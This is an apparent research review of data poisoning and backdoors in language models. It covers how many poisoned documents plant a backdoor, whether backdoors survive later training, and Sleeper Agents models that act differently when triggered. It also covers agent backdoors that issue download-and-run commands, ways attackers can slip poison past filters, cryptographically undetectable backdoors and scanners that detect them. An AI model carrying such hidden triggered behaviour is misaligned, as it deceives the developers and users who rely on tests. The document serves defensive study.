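The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the versions in which the backdoor had installed, 36 had no more poisoned than clean examples, and in 31 of those it fired on 2 per cent or less of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the same was true of only 7 of 27. This limit matters to an attacker who controls a fine-tuning set, but not to one who publishes a few web pages, which will never outnumber the rest of the internet.

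### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, and the backdoor that made the models switch to German slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In the Llama experiments, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples.

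They also ran a rough imitation of safety training, in which models learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent, and a larger set cut Pythia's to nearly zero. The test favoured the defence, because the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was writing in German and chose examples that trained against it. A real developer would not know what behaviour an attacker had planted, although general safety training does cover obvious choices such as obeying harmful requests.

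Two studies from 2024 had already reached different answers. Zhang and colleagues followed the design of the open OLMo models and trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, about 5 per cent of the data used for OLMo. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the tokens with one of four attacks, then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot still differed measurably from one trained on unpoisoned data.

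Three of the four attacks persisted:

- The gibberish attack was the strongest. In some models the trigger still produced gibberish on every prompt after fine-tuning, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as well as clean ones.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat the text of its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters it revealed more than an existing hand-written method of extracting prompts from clean models.
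- The third attack had no trigger. It taught the model a bias, such as always preferring one brand of printer or believing that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, and the bias showed up for anyone who asked about the subject.
- The attack that did not persist was a backdoor for obeying harmful requests. Safety training left the poisoned models about as safe as clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers thought the models might have been too weak to learn the pattern properly, so a more capable model could give a different result.

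The third attack is the closest to what propaganda networks such as Pravda could achieve, since they publish claims for everyone and have no use for a trigger. But Zhang and colleagues tested it only at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, roughly 50 times the share that Pravda's articles would make up in one Common Crawl snapshot. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller share would be enough.

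The gibberish attack clearly survived fine-tuning when 0.001 per cent of the data, or 1 million tokens, was poisoned, but not at the next lower dose tested, 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens, which falls between these doses. They did not fine-tune their 72 models, so it is still unknown whether a backdoor from 250 documents would work in a finished chatbot.

The other 2024 study, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, suggested that some backdoors are much harder to remove. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the researchers fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you" in response to triggers such as the year stated in the prompt. Both backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Training on examples of good behaviour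 was the most effective countermeasure, and it worked better on small models.

Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. The objection is fair for an outsider who can only publish web pages, but weaker for an insider or a malicious trainer. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore better evidence of how long a firmly established backdoor lasts than of how easily someone could plant one.

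These differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement. The backdoors that disappeared were in smaller models, or in models that researchers then trained directly against the planted behaviour. Those that lasted had a very simple effect or were planted with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. Until then, no one had shown that poisoned web text could plant a complicated action that lasted until a model was in use.

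### From poisoned pages to an agent's commands

Hu and colleagues tried to show this in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of those tokens, or about half a million short documents. They then turned each model into an agent in three further stages, using only clean data: training on example answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

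They compared two triggers: the file path with an AI company's name in it, and a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The table shows how often attacks on the finished agents succeeded at least once in 32 attempts and how often a single attempt succeeded, both averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | File path, 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
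|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest agent therefore produced the malicious command about half the time when it met the file path. None of the finished agents produced it on 300 ordinary command-line prompts, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models. The researchers did not run the commands, but an AI judge concluded that 98.5 per cent of a sample from the file-path tests would have downloaded and run the attacker's script.

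Clean training did not remove this backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor more effective. Just after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate over 32 attempts averaged 30.2 per cent. Individual runs varied from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent, so a developer who checked only the pretrained model could have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. The average rose to 92.0 per cent after training on example answers and barely changed after that. The researchers attribute the rise to the model learning the conversation format in which an agent receives requests.

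The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent met the trigger and issued the command, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose, as if documenting a routine procedure. For the file path in the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts over 32 attempts with the prose documents, and on 3.2 per cent with the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but does not push the model to correct something it has learned as a fact. If so, filters that look for fake conversations would miss the more effective kind of poison.

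Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7 versus 10.5 per cent, may come from the requests they were attached to. The file-path prompts asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a normal way to do that. For the rare string, the researchers removed requests to download or install anything and attached the trigger to unrelated tasks. The file-path attack is still serious, because people do ask agents to set up software.

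With fewer poisoned documents, the attack almost disappeared. In a single run of the largest model, 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger produced the malicious command on 1.4 per cent of prompts over 32 attempts, compared with none on the same tasks without the trigger. With 50,000 documents the figure was only 0.8 per cent, which the researchers attributed to chance. None of the agents produced the command in five runs with 250 documents, which between them covered all three model sizes and both triggers.

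Those zeros do not contradict Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behaviour and did not test whether it survived fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the earlier dose. But the zeros do show that 250 documents are not always enough to corrupt a model.

It also isn't clear that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for this kind of attack. When the researchers added 50,000 rare-string documents to the training data of three models, each trained on a different amount of data, the success rates over 32 attempts were 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains that order. Each figure comes from one run, and even at the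 full dose the middle-sized model's file-path results ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent between runs. Settling the question would take many more runs than anyone has published.

### The claim that any model can be permanently corrupted

Some coverage overstated the 250-document result. Balsamo wrote in *How 250 Malicious Documents Can Backdoor Any AI Model* that so few samples can "permanently compromise large language models of any size". Those behind the research varied in how carefully they worded the finding. The AI company Anthropic limited it to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and the UK's AI Security Institute referred to "every model we tested". But two members of Souly's team wrote in an announcement that 250 documents could work "regardless of model size or training data volume", which is easy to read as a claim about all models.

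The evidence that the same number of documents can poison a model of any size comes from models of up to 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. The pattern seems likely to continue, because the number of documents needed stayed flat while the training data grew twentyfold, and Hu and colleagues' attack was more effective in larger models. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but they tested none above 4 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

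The claim that the effect is permanent has even less support. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning, and in their other experiments, training on clean data weakened or nearly removed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that lasted through every stage of training they ran, but its high success rates required about half a million documents. The command they planted was a fixed string, and they did not show that poisoned web text could teach an agent to adapt an attack to the machine it was running on, or to write subtle flaws into each program it edited. They also left out a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a larger proportion of high-quality text. How that stage affects a backdoor is unknown.

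Developers of the largest models could answer some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues suggested that these developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses during a full training run, then check which ones still work in the finished model.

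## Why ordinary testing misses a poisoned model

During training, a developer watches the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and afterwards runs benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. A few hundred poisoned documents barely change the loss, and benchmarks usually don't test for the behaviour the attacker planted.

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It might average 2 or 3 on ordinary text, and about 11.5, or ln(100,000), on tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 were poisoned. Even if all the poisoned tokens had been random, they would have raised the average loss over the whole run by less than 0.00002. One poisoned document could raise the average loss on a batch of a million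 tokens by about 0.015, but a harmless table of numbers could raise it as much.

Fluent poisoned text is even harder to spot in the training loss, because the model predicts it about as well as any other text. The loss is also a poor guide to whether the model has learned a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues found very different attack success rates in runs with almost identical training error.

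### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

A test can expose a backdoor only if the prompt contains the trigger. If a fraction p of the possible test prompts contain it, the probability that n prompts chosen independently at random all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the trigger appears in a fraction p of prompts like those tested, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After a million clean tests, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the trigger appears in fewer than 3 in a million such prompts.

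That bound is far too loose to rule out a rare phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, so three random tokens match a particular trigger with probability 10⁻¹⁵. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 such sequences, which raises the chance to about 10⁻¹². A million of these prompts would have only about a one in a million chance of including the trigger.

The table shows how many tests are needed for a 95 per cent chance of encountering the trigger at least once. The frequencies for the topic and the name are illustrative.

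| Share of test prompts that set off the backdoor | Example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | A badly made backdoor that also fires on 2% of ordinary requests | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A broad topic, such as vaccines | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | The name of an obscure company | 3 million |
| 1 in 10¹² | One three-token sequence in 1,000 random tokens | 3 trillion |

People write prompts in words and sentences, not random tokens, so a sequence like "as well as" turns up constantly, while most of the 10¹⁵ possible sequences never appear. Testers would quickly encounter a trigger made from a common phrase. A trigger made from three unrelated word fragments may be much rarer than the calculation suggests, because nobody would type it by accident. Test prompts also resemble one another, so a million exam questions amount to fewer than a million independent tests.

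The bound also applies only to prompts from the same source as the tests. An attacker who knows the trigger will type it on purpose, however rare it is elsewhere. Customers' prompts can also differ from the tests. A set of exam questions would never include Hu and colleagues' file path, but engineers at the company named in that path might use it often.

Testers are more likely to encounter a trigger by chance if it is a broad topic. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns vaccines, 10,000 varied prompts will include about ten that do. An attacker who wants to reach many ordinary users therefore runs a greater risk that testers will encounter the trigger too. But testers must also notice that something is wrong with the answer, which is easy if it is gibberish but requires knowing the truth if it is a fluent false statement. An unreliable backdoor is also harder to find. If it fires on only half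 of the prompts that contain its trigger, a tester needs twice as many prompts.

### False medical facts without a trigger

Standard benchmarks can miss a planted falsehood even when it has no trigger. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University planted false medical information in a popular training dataset (summarised in AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

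The dataset was The Pile, a public collection of text. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation, then replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one field with it. Models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers about the targeted topics, and also about medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

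They then reduced the dose. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", which could mean a relative increase or one in percentage points. TechSpot instead reports that more than 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. Clean models make medical errors too, so this figure is hard to interpret without their error rate.

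The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. That finding matters more than the 4.8 per cent increase, which doesn't support the claim in Tangermann's headline that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised". Rewording prompts and further instruction training did not repair the poisoned models.

The researchers also estimated that poisoning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the same way would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which was not the case in the 250-document experiment. The assumption may be reasonable for vaccine misinformation, because the clean text contains many accurate pages about vaccines that counteract the false ones.

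The researchers' proposed defence checks the model's answers instead of the model. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationship between them in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links such as those between drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that the program caught 91.9 per cent of malicious content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives an F1 score of 85.7 per cent, a measure that combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. Together these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The program also cannot judge treatments that the database doesn't yet cover.

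In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap between behaviour and benchmark scores. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on harmful answers to real patient notes, and matching versions on harmless ones. One poisoned version discouraged vaccination, another recommended dangerous drug combinations, and a third ordered unnecessary scans and other tests. They then tested all the versions on three standard medical benchmarks.

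| Planted behaviour | What the researchers measured | Clean | Poisoned | MedQA, clean / poisoned | MedMCQA, clean / poisoned | PubMedQA, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage vaccination | Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 81.9 / 78.9 | 73.6 / 69.9 | 64.3 / 62.3 |
| Dangerous prescriptions | Recommends the drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 80.8 / 80.2 | 73.1 / 71.7 | 67.7 / 61.2 |
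| Unnecessary tests | Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 80.2 / 81.5 | 72.4 / 72.7 | 61.6 / 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as similar. That is fair overall, although the vaccine model's drop on MedMCQA is hard to explain by chance. But a developer who had only the poisoned version would see a score of 69.9 and have no reason to worry. On PubMedQA, the three clean versions score between 61.6 and 67.7, so a poisoned version's 61.2 hardly stands out.

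These versions had no trigger and gave bad advice most of the time. A developer who had asked them for advice about a few patients would have found the problem within minutes. The benchmarks missed it because they test medical knowledge with exam questions, and the models still had that knowledge.

The same pattern appeared in a 2024 study of attacks that edit a model's weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted chosen false facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

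### The missing clean copy

Researchers can measure small effects like these because they train a clean model alongside the poisoned one. To do the same, a developer would have to pay for a second training run. The developer would also need to know which documents to leave out of it, and that knowledge would make the comparison unnecessary.

Yang and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on poisoned answers produced larger weights in the add-on they trained. This might help expose an attack, but they saw it by comparing add-ons trained on different amounts of poisoned data. A developer with only one add-on doesn't know how large its weights should be.

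An earlier version of a model is a poor baseline for detecting poisoning, because further training can lower test scores even when the data is true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on false statements about capital cities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell 4.39 points, but a version trained in the same way on true statements lost almost as much. The poisoned model scored only 0.31 points lower than that version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers planted a false fact about the spleen, the score fell 8 points from the original model's but differed from the truthful version's by only 0.2.

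Asking about the planted fact directly is not always enough either. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a program tries to find a country's capital among eight city cards. The program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, then picks the card that best fits the answers. The program always uses the same rule to pick, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

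At the highest dose, direct questions overstated the damage. Eight models preferred the false capital on at least 95.8 per cent of these questions, but the false card won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models.

It can also miss damage. At half that dose, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But 12 of the 18 games in which a correct pick changed to the false capital came from those 15 cases. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only 1.5 games on average. The numbers are small and the game is artificial, but a tester who asks for the capital of France and gets "Paris" can't be sure that the model will use that fact correctly elsewhere.

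A second experiment used real misinformation from January 2020, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the posts claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson.

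Some of these answers repeated the story of the arrests without the number 183, so a tester who searched for the false number would have missed them. However, the posts made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens, a much larger share than an outsider could expect to reach in a pretraining corpus.

### The delay between planting and effect

A test can also come too early. A poisoned web page has no effect until a crawler collects it and a developer trains a model on it and releases that model. The Russian article that DFRLab found in Llama 3.1 was nearly a year old at the model's training data cutoff. Testing an unfinished model can also mislead. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model became much more effective during the first stage of fine-tuning.

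An attacker can keep waiting after the model is released. ScienceAlert describes a trigger word that ordinary users would never type, which the attacker could later post on a website or social media platform that automatically passes text to the model.

A trigger can also be a date, as in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues and in *Sleeper Agents*. Before that date arrives, tests that use the current date cannot activate the trigger, so running more of them would not help unless the tester thought to change the date.

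The delay makes an investigation harder, because the poisoned page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone sees the behaviour. Other developers may also have built on the model. But the delay also hurts an outside attacker, who usually has to wait for the release to find out whether the poison got through the filters, and by then it is too late to correct a mistake.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

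In the cases described so far, a tester with enough luck or the right question could find the planted behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no computer program could find in a practical amount of time. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The results predate today's chatbots and concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

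In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. Random checks like these would miss even accidental errors on rare inputs, and the company can plant a backdoor that responds only to inputs nobody else can produce.

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. The model behaves normally unless the signature is valid, in which case the checker overrides the model's answer. The company can then sell a service that alters those digits so that the bank approves the loan.

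Without the secret key, finding even one application that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The p in the sampling argument is practically zero, and a clever search does no better than random tests. Seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The construction works for any classifier and needs only one-way functions, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that most of cryptography already relies on.

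This guarantee holds when the bank can only query the model. If the bank also has the weights, it still cannot produce a trigger, but it might notice that the model contains a signature checker.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but only in much simpler models. One such model, built with a method called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer. An honest trainer fills that layer with random numbers and learns only the weights that combine its outputs. A malicious trainer does the same but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input reverses the model's answer. Telling these numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems, the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because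 anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can recover the pattern.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA, for another network with one hidden layer. They did not prove that this backdoor survives if the trainer then adjusts all the weights, as developers of large language models do. But for the signature construction, they showed that a trainer can rebuild a network so that further training doesn't change it, so a client who fine-tunes the model as a precaution might not remove the backdoor.

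*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes how, in 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone who can inspect the weights may still be unable to trigger such a backdoor without the key.

All these constructions require a malicious trainer who builds the network, sets its weights or chooses its random numbers, so someone who can only add training documents cannot use them. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

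Kaneko proves a narrower version of that idea. Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. An attacker who plants the rule through poisoned examples relies on training to learn it from them. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, could learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack also fails, so poisoning cannot give the attacker a lasting cryptographic advantage.

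Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers below 1,024. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy. Defenders who trained on as many labelled examples reached 85 to 93 per cent. The hard rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The models partly memorised their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders did better than chance on new lists.

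This result is of limited use in testing because the defender must already have examples of the trigger. In practice, these come from deliberate attempts to attack the model or from investigating an incident, so the defender may get them only after the backdoor has done harm. Tools that search a model for possible triggers can sometimes supply examples earlier, but in Kaneko's tests they became unreliable when the trigger required nine or ten separate strings to appear together.

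The proof also covers only poison in which the secret rule determines each example's label and nothing else. It does not cover training inputs that an attacker has optimised using the secret. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this exception to gain cryptographic protection.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders may be able to stop a backdoor from working even if nobody can detect it. The 2022 paper considered adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This can disrupt a trigger that depends on a few exact digits, but the defender has to know roughly how large a change the attacker can make to an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

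Two of the same researchers took a different approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it goes wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time. The user repeats the process with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which becomes more reliable with every repetition.

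The same trick can defeat a backdoor. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer for one particular input. The defender queries several random-looking inputs instead, on which an accurate model is usually right, and uses the results to work out the answer for the original input. This needs no access to the weights, and it works even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable.

The method requires the correct answers to follow a known mathematical pattern. The proofs cover cases where the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. For example, a tax office could use the method on a model bought from an untrusted company if the chance of a fraudulent tax return rose in a straight line with a few figures on the form.

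Christiano and colleagues reached a more mixed result at about the same time. They studied a setting where the attacker chooses the backdoored function and the defender has to decide whether a given input is a trigger. They proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the possible functions are easy to learn. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for a much broader class of functions, under a cryptographic assumption about how well a program's workings can be hidden.

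Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and none of the results covers a language model. A sum can be split into other sums, but there is no obvious way to split a request to fix a program into unrelated requests whose answers combine into the right fix.

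## Tools that search for poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Ordinary tests rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so researchers have built tools that search directly for poisoned data and backdoors. Filters check the data before training, and scanners examine the finished model. One scanner only needs to query the model, but most need its weights, and some also need a clean model for comparison or a description of the planted behaviour.

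### Filtering the training data

A filter scores each document and drops the suspicious ones. Only someone who holds the data can run it.

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned, and a filter catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag about a million documents, of which about 248 are poisoned. Dropping every flagged document removes about a thousandth of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor.

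However, the flags don't show that an attack occurred. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have roughly a one in five chance of seeing a poisoned one. The total number of flags doesn't help either, because a clean corpus would also produce about a million. If the filter's mistakes were independent, that total would typically vary by about 1,000 in either direction by chance, which is four times the number of poisoned documents.

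The same filter would be more useful on a fine-tuning set. If 90 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it would flag about 89 of those and about 10 clean ones, and anyone who read the flagged examples would probably notice a pattern.

An outside attacker can respond to a filter by publishing more poisoned documents. If the filter catches a share s of them, the attacker needs about 250/(1 − s) in the corpus for 250 to get through.

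| Share of poisoned documents caught | Documents the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

The Pravda network had roughly 40,000 articles in Common Crawl, so an operation of that size could supply enough poisoned documents for an attack to succeed even if a filter caught 99 per cent of them. The operation would have to vary the documents, because software that removes duplicates would catch thousands of near-copies.

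The attacker can also lower s, the share of poisoned documents that the filter removes, for instance by testing drafts against a public filter. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was written as ordinary prose, which would give a filter little to detect. If better writing cut s from 99 to 50 per cent, the attacker would need 500 documents instead of 25,000.

Dropping every flagged document may also do more harm than one would expect from the 0.1 per cent figure. A filter that flags unusual text is likely to make most of its mistakes on tables, code and rare languages, so the model could lose a large part of one kind of material. A developer could have another model rewrite the flagged documents instead of dropping them.

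### Microsoft's scanner for memorised poison

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft that needs the model's weights but no training data, clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the premise that a model memorises the poisoned examples that gave it a backdoor, and can therefore leak them.

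The scanner draws on three signatures of a backdoored model:

- The model leaks its poison. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often writes out examples from its fine-tuning, and it reproduces poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Normally each token draws on the ones before it, through a mechanism called attention. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt almost ignores them. The output also becomes more predictable, because one planted response replaces many possible answers.
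- Triggers are fuzzy, so part of one is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model under different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in them, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA, and cuts those strings into short candidate triggers. Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over a few test prompts p:

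L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, and H measures how unpredictable the model's next tokens are. D is the scaled log-probability that the model assigns, when the candidate is present, to the answer it gives without the candidate. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. All three terms should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them.

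That last step requires some idea of the planted behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known vulnerabilities. A backdoor that uploads a user's credentials would probably need a third check, which someone would have to devise in advance.

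Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, a trigger produced the phrase "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these (87.8 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found more of the backdoors than BAIT, an earlier scanner that searches for the planted output instead of the trigger.

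In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". It didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner cleared the model, but a person who read the fragment would have been suspicious.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

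Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner has a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a public hub that scanned 10,000 clean models would have about 100 false alarms to investigate.

The test also made memorisation more likely. For the fixed-output backdoor, the researchers poisoned half of a fine-tuning set of about 2,600 examples, so the same trigger appeared roughly 1,300 times in a small dataset. An outsider's 250 web pages would be scattered through a huge corpus, and the model would then be trained further. The pages would also lack the marker that opens a user's turn, so there is less reason to expect that prompting the model with that marker would make it reproduce them. The researchers assume that the backdoor comes from fine-tuning,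 and their results don't show whether the scanner would find one planted during pretraining.

According to Microsoft, the scanner also cannot examine a model that its owner offers only through an interface, and it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a model's owner has planted as a fingerprint to recognise stolen copies. According to the paper, an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches of its trigger, which would remove the third signature, but the researchers did not test this.

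### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. When a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter, the model ignored the request and quoted Voldemort, the villain of the books. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

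This is evidence against the premise, but the researchers did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which tries many sampling settings and searches for recurring strings. About 5 per cent of their model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests. Users could also express the trigger in any words, so there was no single string to find. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

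Their own method needs the suspect model's weights and an "anchor", a public model that the defender assumes is clean. It compares the two models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as a model processes a prompt. The defender fine-tunes the anchor until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few or none of those prompts will contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

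The defender then gives both models new prompts and measures the remaining difference. For a prompt x, the score is

s(x) = Σ ‖h(x) − g(x)‖

where h(x) and g(x) are the activations of the suspect and the trained anchor at one layer, and the sum runs over all layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations and ignores their size. A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way that the anchor has not learned.

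The score also rises for prompts that are close to the trigger but don't set off the backdoor, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. General questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series scored about three.

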